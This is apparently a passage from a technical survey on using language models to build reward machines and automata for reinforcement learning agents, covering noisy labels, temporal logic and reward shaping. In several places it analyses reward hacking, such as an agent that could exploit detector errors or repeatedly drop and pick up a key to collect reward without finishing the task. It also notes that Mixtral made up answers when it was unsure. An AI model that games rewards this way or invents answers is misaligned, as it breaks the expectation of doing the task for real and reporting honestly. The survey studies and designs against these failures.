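Parac and Ardon compared three ways of tracking the machine state. Naive tracking treats every label as correct. Independent updating, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, keeps a belief but doesn't use the prior about which events can hold in each machine state. The full belief does use that prior. As an upper bound, Parac and Ardon also trained agents with the same machines and rewards as the full belief, but with perfect labels in place of Gemma's. These are the success rates in the robot scenes, averaged over five runs:

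| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Full belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The full belief performs as well as perfect labels on three of the four tasks, even though two of those three involve the window, which Gemma detects badly. However, naive tracking and independent updating used machines without the extra states for preconditions, so some of the full belief's advantage over them may come from those states. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, where the labels are good, all four variants perform about equally well.

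In Close+Lock, the robot has to close the drawer and the window and then lock both. It is the only task that requires detecting that they are closed, and the belief doesn't fully make up for the bad labels. But wrong labels don't fully explain the success rate of 0.53, which also depends on the learning algorithm. The table uses Implicit Q-Learning, which learns from recorded data. With Flow Q-Learning, which also learns from recorded data, success on Close+Lock rose to 0.92 with the same kind of labels and rewards, but success on both cube tasks fell.

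Parac and Ardon also ran a more controlled test in GeoGrid, where they started with perfect labels and flipped each one with a fixed probability. In the Logic task, the agent must visit all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. In the Safety task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. A flip rate of 2% put the naively tracked machine in a wrong state in 46% of Logic episodes and 37% of Safety episodes.

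| Task, with 2% of labels flipped | Naive | Independent updating | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Safety | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

On Logic, the naive agent's success rate of 0.55 is almost exactly the share of episodes in which its machine state stayed correct. Independent updating failed completely on this task, which shows that keeping probabilities isn't enough if the prior is bad. Parac and Ardon attribute the failure to a flat prior, which treats every event as equally likely to be true or false beforehand. With that prior, each event keeps a 2% probability even when the detector reports nothing, so the belief drifts through the machine's states while the agent does nothing relevant.

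### Where the error rates come from

The update needs a true positive rate and a false positive rate for every event. Parac and Ardon estimate them by comparing Gemma's labels with correct labels on a small set of trajectories. A simulator can provide the correct labels, but for a real robot, somebody would have to watch recordings and mark the events. The method would then still need some manual labelling, though less than labelling a whole training set.

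The estimated error rates don't have to be very precise when errors are rare. With 2% of labels flipped, assuming half or twice the true rate changed success on Logic by at most 0.02. With 5% flipped, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 0.52 to 0 because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

Parac and colleagues tested how far a belief can compensate for detection errors when the agent must also learn the machine from noisy traces. With sensors at 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in sequence. Performance began to fall at four locations and dropped sharply at five. The chance of recording a successful episode without any detection errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, so the algorithm has few error-free examples of long tasks to learn from.

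They also tried a simpler remedy, which accepts an event only if its probability exceeds a threshold. Unlike the belief, this requires choosing the threshold. In the coffee task with sensors at 80% confidence, 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every detection, so the algorithm couldn't learn any machine.

### Errors that repeat

The flip test suits the belief update, which assumes that errors at different steps are independent, as the flips are. But a vision model's errors are often correlated. If it misjudges a closed window in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next, which looks almost identical.

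In the two-state example, a second detection would raise the probability of u1 from 2/3 to 8/9, and a third would raise it to 26/27. These updates are correct if each detection is new evidence. If the agent is standing still in front of something that the detector mistakes for coffee, the later detections add no evidence and the probability should stay at 2/3.

Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents act on such false confidence. In one environment, a mining robot has to dig up gold but can't reliably tell it from iron pyrite. If the robot gives a square a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there again doesn't change that chance, but independent updating raises the estimated probability of having found gold to 51% after two digs and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The trained agent dug at the same square repeatedly. In another environment, an agent that had to clean a kitchen often stayed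 in the foyer, where it kept growing more confident that the chores were done. Naive tracking caused a different problem in a driving task, where the agent often reversed through red lights because the car's forward-facing camera doesn't show the traffic light when the car is reversing.

Their remedy is to train a network that reads the whole history and predicts the machine state directly, so it can learn which detections are repeats. Agents with this network performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. But training the network took 2,000 episodes per environment, each labelled with the true machine states, and the network works for only one machine. That is a serious drawback if a language model writes a new machine for every task.

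Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, without any training, as a labelling function in the driving task. It estimated the machine state nearly as well as their trained classifier, but they measured this on recorded episodes and did not train an agent with GPT-4o's labels.

Repeated errors could do more damage when the belief also determines the reward. Li and colleagues' agents received the true rewards during training, whereas Parac and Ardon's system calculates rewards from the belief. If an agent found a view that the detector consistently gets wrong, it could stay there, push the belief towards the finished state, and collect most of the reward without doing the task. Parac and Ardon's experiments don't test this risk. Their robot agents learned from recordings, so they couldn't search for such views, and the only live training was in GeoGrid, where the distilled classifier made almost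 no errors.

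## Writing the automaton directly from a task description

The methods for coping with wrong detections all start from a finished reward machine. The most direct way to get one from a language model is to give the model the task description and convert its answer into states and transitions. The earliest system used hand-written rules for most of this conversion, while in later systems the language model writes the automaton itself.

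### Turning numbered steps into states

Yang and colleagues took the rule-based approach in 2022. Their algorithm, GLM2FSA, produces a controller whose transitions are labeled with actions, not rewards, but later systems kept its method of turning each step of a written plan into a state.

The prompt consists of the words "Steps for:", the task and the number [1], and GPT-3 continues the list. For crossing the road at a traffic light, it wrote four steps. An ordinary program does the rest. It uses a grammar parser to find each verb and the noun that belongs to it, such as "cross road". It treats this phrase as an action unless a keyword ("if", "wait", "after" or "until") marks it as a condition. It then creates one state for each step, plus a final state with no way out, and adds arrows according to the keywords:

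| State | GPT-3's step | Keyword | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | locate the light | none | locate the light and go to q2 |
| q2 | wait for green | wait | if the light is green, go to q3; otherwise stay |
| q3 | look both ways | none | look and go to q4 |
| q4 | cross if no cars are coming | if | if no car is coming, cross and finish; otherwise stay |

A step can also refer to another step by number, as in "proceed to [1]", and the program then adds an arrow to that step's state. Without such references, the automaton is a single chain.

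The rules only work if GPT-3 uses the expected words, so Yang and colleagues raise the probability of the keywords in its output. Any mistakes in the plan also end up in the automaton. In the table, the agent checks the light in q2 and the cars in q4. If the light turns red while the agent waits for a car to pass, the agent will cross on red. Yang and colleagues found this mistake with a model checker. They can also ask GPT-3 to split a step into substeps, but more detail doesn't guarantee a better plan. In one detailed version, GPT-3 added a check for cars after the crossing, and the resulting controller could cross the road a second time.

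### Having the language model write the transitions

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues replaced the grammar parser with more prompts. GPT-3.5 first gives advice as a traffic expert and maps it onto the available events. It then receives the task description and the mapped steps, and writes the states and transitions that each step needs. The model can therefore interpret wording that no hand-written rule covers. But the program that collects its answers still adds a state for each step in order and makes the last state the only accepting one, so the result again tends to be a chain.

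This caused a problem in one test, where the car could take any route to its destination. GPT-3.5's first automaton included intersection J, which the true reward machine did not require, and the model dropped J only after the car's experience contradicted the automaton.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues use their MixedR prompt for more complex automata. The prompt gives example automata, followed by the new task and the sentence "Let's think step by step". The model then outputs a description and a complete automaton in text form. This procedure does not require states to correspond to steps.

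A chain is correct when the environment forces the order, as in DoorKey, but not when the task leaves the order open. Alinejad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LANTERN*, use a single prompt that asks the model to do the following:

- extract the subgoals and any order between them
- define states as milestones
- specify the transitions
- choose the initial and accepting states
- describe each state in words

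The example task is to collect a key and a shield in a dungeon, then get a sword from a chest, and finally defeat a dragon. The generated automaton has five states in a row, with arrows for the key, the shield, the sword and the dragon. It therefore requires the key before the shield, although the task description doesn't.

If the agent picks up the shield first, the automaton stays in its initial state, which has no arrow for the shield. If the shield event is lasting, the agent can fetch the key next, and the automaton will advance on the key and then on the shield one step later. If the event is momentary, the automaton can't advance past the key unless the agent can pick up the shield again.

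Allowing both orders would take one more state, for "shield but no key". In general, collecting n items in a fixed order takes n + 1 states, while collecting them in any order takes 2ⁿ, as with the yellow checkpoints. A prompt that asks for a small machine therefore makes the model more likely to choose a fixed order.

Splitting the job into several prompts may make the output more accurate. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the actions, rewards and states of a robot's environment in stages, with each finished part added to the next prompt. In preliminary experiments, this gave more accurate and coherent output than a single pass. This result is only indirect evidence about reward machines, but several systems that generate them also work in stages. Parac and Ardon, for example,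 first generate the events, then generate small machines for parts of the task, and then combine those machines.

### A fixed format with an "else" line

Creus Castanyer and colleagues ask GPT-4o for the states, initial state, transitions and non-zero rewards together, in a strict text format. Each transition takes one line, such as `(u1, not_has_key) -> u0`. They also forbid comments in the output and ask for as few states and transitions as possible.

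A fixed format lets a short program parse the machine without interpreting English. The program can also reject a machine before training if a transition leads to an undeclared state or a reward belongs to a transition that doesn't exist.

The machine that Creus Castanyer and colleagues print for Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, would fail both checks. The agent has to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The machine's declared states are u0 to u3, but its last transition leads to u4. It also assigns all four rewards to transitions from u0 to u1, so a program that followed it literally would give 0.25 for the wood and nothing afterwards. This is presumably a misprint, because the agent learned the whole task.

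The prompt also requires an "else" line for each state, such as `(u0, else) -> u0`, which applies when none of the state's named events hold. This gives the machine a next state for every possible label. A full transition table would do the same. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which tests language models on problems such as converting a text pattern into an automaton, uses a prompt that requires such a table in JSON, with an entry for every combination of state and symbol. The DoorKey machine has four states and four events, so its table would have 4 × 2⁴ = 64 entries, or 32 without the impossible labels in which has_key and not_has_key agree. With "else", the transitions take eight lines.

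Using "else" can hide an omission. To fill in a full table, the model has to specify what happens when the agent drops the key. With "else", a machine that has no rule for the dropped key looks as complete as one that does.

An "else" line also doesn't determine what happens when two of a state's named events hold at once. Parac and Ardon's formulas can, by using "and not" to exclude the other event.

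ARM-FM also has the model describe each machine state to the agent in a plain instruction, such as "Pick up a blue key". If the agent trains on only one task, any distinct sentences should work, because it only has to tell the states apart. The wording matters when the agent gets a new machine and has to recognise a familiar subtask. Alinejad and colleagues use state descriptions in a similar way, to find related states in earlier tasks, but the descriptions in their example are ambiguous. One state has the description "collect key", although the automaton enters it only after the agent has collected the key.

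### The generator and the critic

In ARM-FM, one prompt makes a model the generator, which writes a draft, and another makes a model the critic. The critic has to cite specific transitions, list concrete changes, and end with a verdict that changes are or are not required. The generator then revises the draft, and the two alternate for several rounds. For DoorKey, a person confirmed that the machine was correct after three iterations. The critic's instructions tell it to check these points:

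- Compactness: the machine has as few states and transitions as possible, and "else" covers all events that make no difference.
- Events: each event is a meaningful true-or-false condition and not a raw action.
- Coverage: each state handles every possible change in the important events, either with its own transition or through "else". The critic should also identify missing edge cases.
- Rewards: progress earns a positive reward, and setbacks earn a penalty or nothing. The amounts must not allow reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task.
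- Task logic: the order of the states enforces what the task requires, with no unreachable states or accidental loops.
- Format: the machine follows the template exactly, with descriptive event names and no comments.

Once every state has an "else" line, the coverage check can't detect a forgotten edge case, because the machine formally handles every change. Only the request for missing edge cases can reveal one. That request conflicts somewhat with keeping the machine compact, since handling an edge case usually adds a transition.

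Here is an invented but plausible round for DoorKey, not a record of what GPT-4o wrote:

| First draft | Critic's objection | Revised machine |
|---|---|---|
| u0 to u1 on pickup, reward 0.2 | pickup is an action, and the agent can take it with nothing in front of it | u0 to u1 on has_key, reward 0.2 |
| u1 to u1 on near_door, reward 0.1 | the agent can stand by the door and earn 0.1 at every step | removed |
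| no transition for dropping the key | the machine stays in u1 when the agent no longer has the key | u1 to u0 on not_has_key, reward −0.2 |
| u1 to u2 on is_door_in_env_open, reward 0.3 | none | unchanged |
| u2 to u3 on at_goal, reward 1.0 | none | unchanged |

GPT-4o eventually produced the revised machine. The penalty in the third row matters as much as the transition, because without the penalty the agent could repeatedly earn 0.2 by dropping the key and picking it up again.

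A second generator writes the Python functions, and a second critic checks them. A person can replace the critic in any round. The generator then receives all earlier drafts and criticisms, followed by the person's comment in ordinary English. The person doesn't need to know the format, but somebody still has to check that the next draft makes the requested change.

### Behaviour trees as an alternative

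The DoorKey machine needs only one transition back to an earlier state. If a task has k subtasks and the agent can undo any of them, every state may need a transition to each earlier state, for a total of up to k(k − 1)/2. Ten subtasks could require 45 of these transitions, and the language model could omit any of them.

A behaviour tree can go back without these transitions. It is a hierarchy of checks and actions that a program runs from the top at every step. Each node returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order until one doesn't succeed, and a fallback node runs them in order until one doesn't fail.

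Behaviour trees are often used to control robots; they select the robot's actions but don't give rewards. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) reports that researchers first used language models to fill in fixed templates for these trees and later to write whole trees. *BTGenBot-2* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a small model with about a billion parameters to write a tree in XML, a structured text format, from a task description and a list of the robot's actions.

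In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) instead use the tree to reward a learning agent. They wrote a template with the same branch for every subtask. The branch first checks whether the subtask is complete. If not, it checks whether the agent is near the relevant object and, if so, waits for the agent to act on it. These two checks give a reward when their condition becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false. The tree also restricts which actions the agent can take. For instance, an agent on its way to a door can only turn and move forward.

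ChatGPT-5 fills in the template by listing the subtasks and writing a completion condition, a nearness condition and two sets of allowed actions for each. For DoorKey, it listed getting the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. The tree checks the subtasks from the beginning at every step, so if the agent drops the key on the way to the door, the tree returns to the first subtask.

The solver Z3 then tests the conditions against a logical model of the environment, and the system sends any failure back to ChatGPT-5. In LockedRoom, a MiniGrid level in which the key is in a side room, ChatGPT-5 first wrote that opening that room's door was complete if the door's state was "open". But an agent standing in the doorway hides the door, and the simulator then gives the door's state as −1, so the condition would have become false as the agent went through. After Z3 detected this, ChatGPT-5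 added −1 as an acceptable value.

Being able to return to earlier subtasks made a large difference in one of Potteiger and colleagues' tests, where a robot gripper had to move a block to one of two targets. When each subtask gave its reward only once and the tree never went back, the success rate was close to zero. With the full tree, it was over 60%, even without restrictions on the agent's actions.

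For three subtasks, the tree is larger than a hierarchical reward machine, which is built from smaller reward machines. The tree has 16 nodes, and the reward machines in its leaves have 18 states and 36 transitions in total. The hierarchical reward machine has 13 states and 24 transitions for comparable rewards. The tree's advantage is that each new subtask adds one branch of the same size, while adding a subtask to the reward machine also requires transitions back to its earlier states.

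The template also assumes that a completed subtask can stay complete. This holds for fetching a key, but if the task is to visit a red square and then a blue one, the agent undoes the first subtask as soon as it leaves the red square. The tree would send it back to the red square, whereas a reward machine would move to a state that records the visit.

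## Reaching the automaton through temporal logic, smaller machines or yes/no questions

A language model that writes an automaton directly has to list every state and transition. It can avoid this by writing a temporal logic formula or several small machines, which an ordinary program then turns into the full automaton. It can also let a learning algorithm build the automaton and only answer yes/no questions about example sequences.

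An automaton can have many states and arrows to list. In one GeoGrid task, the agent has to visit all six objects, two of each colour. If any order is allowed, the automaton needs 2⁶ = 64 states, one for each set of visited objects, and 192 arrows, one for each object still missing from each set.

If the agent must visit both red objects before any blue one, and both blue objects before any green one, the task takes longer to describe but the automaton is much smaller, because most of the 64 sets can no longer occur. The automaton needs a start state, two states for having visited one red object or the other, and one state for having visited both. Blue and green add three states each in the same way, which makes 10 states, plus a rejecting state for visits out of order.

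In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 write the ordered machine directly. The paper's own version has 18 transitions, which is consistent with twelve for visits in the right order and six for visits out of order. The prompt described the task in detail, including what should happen if the agent breaks the order. o3 wrote a correct machine in all five attempts. GPT-4o failed in all five, each time because of a single wrong transition. Both models were always right on three simpler GeoGrid tasks.

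Parac and Ardon later got a correct machine for the same task from Gemma-4-31B in all ten attempts, so current models don't need an indirect method for a machine with 18 arrows. The version with 192 arrows gives a model many more chances to make the kind of mistake GPT-4o made.

### Writing a formula for a compiler

Language models are now the most common tool for translating English into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Some earlier systems sorted each instruction into one of a fixed set of patterns and filled in the blanks. A formula combines events with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and it uses a few operators for time:

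- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q: q holds eventually, and p holds at every step before that ("until").
- X p: p holds at the next step.

Any such formula over finite traces has an equivalent deterministic automaton, as *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) explains, and existing software can build it. Take the task of delivering coffee to the office without ever stepping on a decoration:

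F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

One way to compile this is formula progression, which Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, use to track an agent's progress. After each step, the program rewrites the formula so that it expresses what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Each distinct formula becomes a state. The rewriting rules are short:

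- An event becomes "true" if it holds at this step and "false" if it doesn't.
- F p becomes (p rewritten) ∨ F p.
- G p becomes (p rewritten) ∧ G p.
- p U q becomes (q rewritten) ∨ ((p rewritten) ∧ p U q).

When the agent gets the coffee, the first half of the formula becomes F office ∨ F(coffee ∧ F office). The second alternative can't be true unless the first is, so this simplifies to F office. The other half, G ¬decoration, stays as it is until the agent steps on a decoration, when it becomes false. Applying the rules to every label gives four states:

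| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Arrows out |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | coffee: q1; coffee and office together: q2; decoration: q3 |
| q1 | F office ∧ G ¬decoration | office: q2; decoration: q3 |
| q2 | G ¬decoration | decoration: q3 |
| q3 | false | none |

A decoration leads to q3 whatever else is true, and in every other case the automaton stays in its current state. The accepting state is q2, because a trace that ends there has completed everything required. A reward machine for this task would normally end the episode when it reaches q2.

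The arrow from q0 to q2 exists because "eventually" includes the present step. A person drawing the automaton might forget it, or might leave it out on purpose because the same shortcut ended episodes too early in the office task with noisy sensors.

For the six objects in any order, the formula is six "eventually" clauses joined by "and", and the compiler produces the 64 states. The ordered version also takes six clauses:

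(¬blue U red circle) ∧ (¬blue U red triangle) ∧ (¬green U blue circle) ∧ (¬green U blue triangle) ∧ F green circle ∧ F green triangle

The formula doesn't need separate "eventually" clauses for the red and blue objects, because "until" already requires its right-hand side to happen. The formula compiles into the 10 states and the rejecting state.

### How large the automaton can become

Each additional "eventually" clause for a new object doubles the number of states. *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) describes the general problem that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The language model doesn't have to write those states, but the agent still has to learn what to do in each one it reaches.

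Abate and colleagues tested tasks that offer eight alternative routes, each with four targets in sequence, and one thing to avoid throughout. The automata averaged 1,162 states and 6,510 transitions. An earlier method, DeepLTL, builds the whole automaton and searches its paths before acting, and it failed to choose a single action within ten minutes. Abate and colleagues instead build each state only when the agent reaches it. Their agent built about seven states per task and succeeded 79% of the time. A compiled automaton can therefore be usable even if it is too large to build in full, although a person could hardly review it state by state.

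A formula saves little work when the task is a fixed sequence, because the automaton is then a short chain. It can also lose useful detail. For DoorKey, the obvious formula is F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)), where "key" means that the agent is holding the key. Its automaton has no arrow back when the agent drops the key, because the formula only requires the agent to have held the key at some point. To get that arrow, the formula has to require the agent to keep the key until the door opens:

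F(key ∧ (key U (door ∧ F goal)))

A model that writes the automaton directly can add a transition and attach a penalty to it. An automaton compiled from a temporal logic formula only accepts or rejects traces, so someone still has to add the rewards.

### When the formula is wrong

A working compiler adds no errors, but it carries any error in the formula into the automaton. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* contains two examples. Li and colleagues print the GeoGrid tasks both as reward machines and as temporal logic formulas, which they used to instruct a baseline agent. For the six-object task, the ordering part of the formula is (¬blue U red) ∧ (¬green U blue). This requires only one red object before the first blue one, and one blue object before the first green one. The formula therefore allows an agent to visit the red, blue and green circles and then the red, blue and green triangles, which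 the task forbids.

Because the formula permits more orders, it compiles into 40 states instead of 10, plus a rejecting state in either case. Someone who had worked out the expected size might notice, but the compiler would give no warning.

The error in the printed formula for the Safety task is easier to catch. The formula forbids triangles, as the task does, but it also requires the agent to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle, so no trace can satisfy it. A program can detect this by checking whether the compiled automaton has any path to an accepting state.

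A formula can also be correct for infinite traces but wrong for episodes that end. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example p ∧ G(p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p)), where the arrow means "if … then". Over an infinite trace, this formula makes p true at every other step. No finite trace satisfies it, because each occurrence of p requires another two steps later.

Other errors come from ambiguity in the English instructions. Saha and colleagues point out that an instruction to go first to A, then to B and stay there could mean either that the agent must not visit B before A or that it may. Two of the benchmarks they examined consistently assume the second reading, which Saha and colleagues argue makes "first" redundant. They removed 60 examples, almost a third of the two benchmarks, because the two readings led to different formulas.

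On one of these benchmarks, a set of robot instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 gave a correct formula 86.2% of the time before this clean-up and 93.4% afterwards, using ordinary prompting with a few examples. Many of the apparent errors were probably reasonable readings of unclear sentences. Writing the automaton directly would not avoid this problem, because the model would still have to choose between the same readings.

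### Combining smaller machines

Parac and Ardon have the language model split a task into independent sub-goals and write one reward machine for each. Their prompt defines two sub-goals as independent if they can be completed in either order and the events of one don't constrain the other. Steps that must happen in order stay in the same machine. A rule for the whole task, such as never picking up a box, becomes a set of rejecting transitions in the main machine.

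A program then combines the small machines into their cross-product, which runs them side by side. A state of the combined machine is a list of the current states of its parts, and the task is complete when every part is complete.

In one task, a robot must open both a drawer and a window, either of which may be locked. The drawer and the window each have a machine with three states (locked, unlocked and open), two arrows forward and two back, so the language model writes six states and eight arrows in total. The combined machine has 3 × 3 = 9 states and 24 arrows, even if only one condition can change at a time.

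Parac and Ardon tested this against a prompt that asked for one machine for the whole task. They used the same model, Gemma-4-31B, the same events and the same twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each. The smaller machines combined into a correct machine in all 120 attempts. The single-machine prompt succeeded in 87, with almost all its failures in three robot tasks, where it never succeeded:

| Task | Smaller machines | Single machine |
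|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Close and lock both | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Cube in drawer | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Six objects in GeoGrid, in order of colour | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The model seems to struggle when a task has several valid orders and also has conditions that can become false again, because the machine then needs arrows back from every combination of partial progress. Parac and Ardon point out that the three tasks have several valid orders, but that alone can't explain the failures, because the six-object task also lets the agent choose between circle and triangle within each colour. Conditions that can become false again aren't enough either, since the drawer in "cube in drawer" can close again and the model always got that task right. The single-machine prompt told the model to handle all valid orders, so the failures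 don't come from a missing instruction.

Splitting helps most on such tasks and does little for the ordered six-object task. Under Parac and Ardon's rule, the order between the colours makes the sub-goals depend on each other, so there is no independent part to separate. Six separate two-state machines would give the 64-state product, which accepts the objects in any order. A model that mistakenly splits dependent sub-goals would therefore lose the ordering rule, even if every small machine were correct.

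### Answering yes/no questions

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, never ask the language model for an automaton or a formula. They give it the task description and ask whether particular sequences are acceptable. The model can reason in writing first, but a grammar forces it to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A conventional algorithm chooses the questions and builds the automaton:

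1. Find the two smallest automata that agree with all the examples labelled so far.
2. Choose a sequence that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
3. Ask the language model about it. Store a "yes" or "no" as a new example, and ignore "unsure".
4. Repeat until the question budget runs out, then return the smallest automaton that agrees with the examples.

Suppose the examples show that visiting a recharging tile is acceptable and visiting only water is not. One small automaton accepts any sequence that includes a recharge, and another accepts only sequences that end with one. The first accepts "recharge, water" and the second rejects it, so the algorithm queries whether that sequence is acceptable.

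This always produces a valid automaton that agrees with the stored examples, and it doesn't run any code from the language model. But a wrong answer becomes an example that the automaton must match. Because the algorithm favors small automata, it can also miss an exception to a rule if none of its questions involves that exception.

In the test task, a robot on an 8 by 8 grid must avoid lava and eventually recharge, and if it gets wet, it must dry off before recharging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also supply two expert demonstrations, which help when the language model is unsure or the description leaves out a rule. In one demonstration, wind blows the robot off course, and the robot then detours to dry off. The detour would be surprising if the rules were only "avoid lava and recharge", so the algorithm treats the direct route as probably unacceptable and adds it as a negative example.

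The algorithm repeats this with new guesses and keeps the automaton D with the lowest score

U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D),

where ξ is the demonstration and π_D is the policy of an expert who is trying to satisfy D. The first term is large if the demonstration would be surprising under D. The second penalises large automata, and λ sets its weight.

The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with up to 32 questions per round. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found the following:

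- Without any questions, the demonstrations never led to an automaton that scored as well as the correct one within the rounds allowed. With more questions, scores generally improved, and many runs found exactly the correct automaton.
- Even with all three rules in the description, the algorithm needed 5 to 15 rounds of learning from the demonstrations.
- Leaving out the rule about drying off made little difference to the method described above, because the demonstrations filled the gap.
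- Allowing "unsure" helped clearly. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer.

They also tried L*, a classical algorithm from 1987 that asks about individual transitions. It did no better and often did worse, because many of its questions made little difference to the result and each one was another chance for a wrong answer. It also can't ignore "unsure" answers, so they had to treat them as "no".

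The second finding seems odd, since the description contained everything the model needed. The reason may be that Mixtral tended to check one rule and then answer. In a printed dialogue, when asked about "recharge, water", it confirmed that the sequence included a recharge and said yes without mentioning the other rules.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose yes/no questions partly because their early attempts to have a model write a whole automaton in a fixed format had failed. The results had "seemingly random structure" and little connection to the task, though the paper gives no figures for this. That reason largely no longer applies to small tasks with complete descriptions. In *Beyond Memorization*, all three models tested wrote the smallest correct automaton for the example language, and o3 and Gemma-4-31B handled the ordered six-object task.

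The method is still useful for finding out what a person meant in unusual cases. In Saha and colleagues' system, two language models produce four candidate formulas, and a program compiles each into an automaton. The program looks for short traces that some of the automata accept and others reject. A language model labels each trace as allowed or not allowed by the task description, and the models that wrote the formulas use these labels to revise them. On the cleaned-up robot instructions, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.4%.

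Saha and colleagues also applied it to Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words. For 89 of 106 laws, most human reviewers agreed that a shortest trace violating the formula also violated the law. This is a fairly weak test, because a formula that is right about one trace can still be wrong about many others.

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) combines yes/no questions with smaller automata. GPT-5.5 answers the questions, and the learning algorithm tolerates some wrong answers. In Minecraft, the system learns one automaton for mining diamonds and another for sleeping at night, then takes their intersection, which accepts only traces that both accept and is a controller rather than a reward machine.

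The agent found a diamond and obeyed the rule in all five trials. Voyager and CodeAct, two systems that write code instead, never did both in the same trial, with or without an added check that the agent sleeps at night. Each version had only five trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the intersection guarantees only that the agent follows the two learned automata, which may misrepresent the instruction.

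### What the model has to write for six objects

| Method | Any order | Both red, then both blue, then both green |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 64 states, 192 arrows | 11 states, 18 arrows |
| Temporal logic | 6 "eventually" clauses | 4 "until" and 2 "eventually" clauses |
| Smaller machines | 6 machines with one arrow each | the same machine as direct writing |
| Yes/no questions, using L* | at least 384 answers | at least 66 answers |

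The last row counts one question for every pair of state and object, and L* would need more in practice. Temporal logic and smaller machines take much less writing when the order is free. When colour fixes the order, a formula is still shorter than 18 arrows, but the model has to get the "until" clauses right. The printed formula in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* shows how easily these clauses can go wrong.

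No published experiment appears to compare writing an automaton directly with writing a formula and compiling it on the same tasks. Parac and Ardon's test is the closest, but it compares one machine with several and doesn't involve formulas. A decisive experiment would give the same models the same event list and task descriptions, with the same number of retries for each method. The tasks would range from two to perhaps eight sub-goals and include fixed orders, free orders, partial orders and conditions that can become false again. An exact equivalence check could then compare each result with a hand-checked automaton and produce a trace for every disagreement.

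Those traces would help separate two causes of error. If a model misinterprets the task, its formula and its automaton should tend to be wrong on the same traces. If it interprets the task correctly but makes mistakes in a long list of transitions, only the automaton should be wrong, and the gap between the two error rates should widen as the number of states grows.

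## Putting rewards on the transitions

A reward machine with the right states and transitions can still lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour if the sizes of its rewards are wrong. Without the penalty for dropping the key, for example, an agent in DoorKey could earn 0.2 every two steps by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99² + 0.2 × 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 10, while finishing the level is worth at most 2.5, so the best policy would be never to open the door.

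The language model can set the reward values itself, as GPT-4o did in ARM-FM. Alternatively, it can write only the structure and a reward for finishing the task, and a short program can compute the other rewards from these.

### ARM-FM's two conditions

ARM-FM's prompts contain no rule for calculating the rewards. Instead, Creus Castanyer and colleagues give two conditions that a finished machine should satisfy:

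- No loop has a positive total. If the agent leaves a machine state and comes back to it, the rewards along the way add up to zero or less.
- The final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing.

They argue that if both conditions hold, a policy that is optimal for the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original sparse reward. They also write that all the machines in their experiments meet the condition on loops, and that the proposition as a whole holds for these machines. The printed machines are small enough to check by hand:

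| Machine | Highest total for a loop | Most the agent can collect before the last transition | Reward for the last transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 |
| KeyCorridor | no loops | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium, with its misprints corrected | no loops | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | +0.2 | 1.4, plus 0.2 for each loop | 1.5 |

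The Meta-World machine breaks the first condition. KeyCorridor and Craftium break the second, and so does UnlockToUnlock if the agent finishes by entering the goal room (0.3) rather than by getting the ball (1.0). The agent also receives the environment's own reward for finishing, which may make up the difference in some of these cases.

Breaking the second condition is often harmless. In Craftium, for example, the agent collects 1.5 for wood, stone and iron, but it can collect each reward only once and needs all three materials for the diamond anyway. Mining the diamond adds another 1.25, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early.

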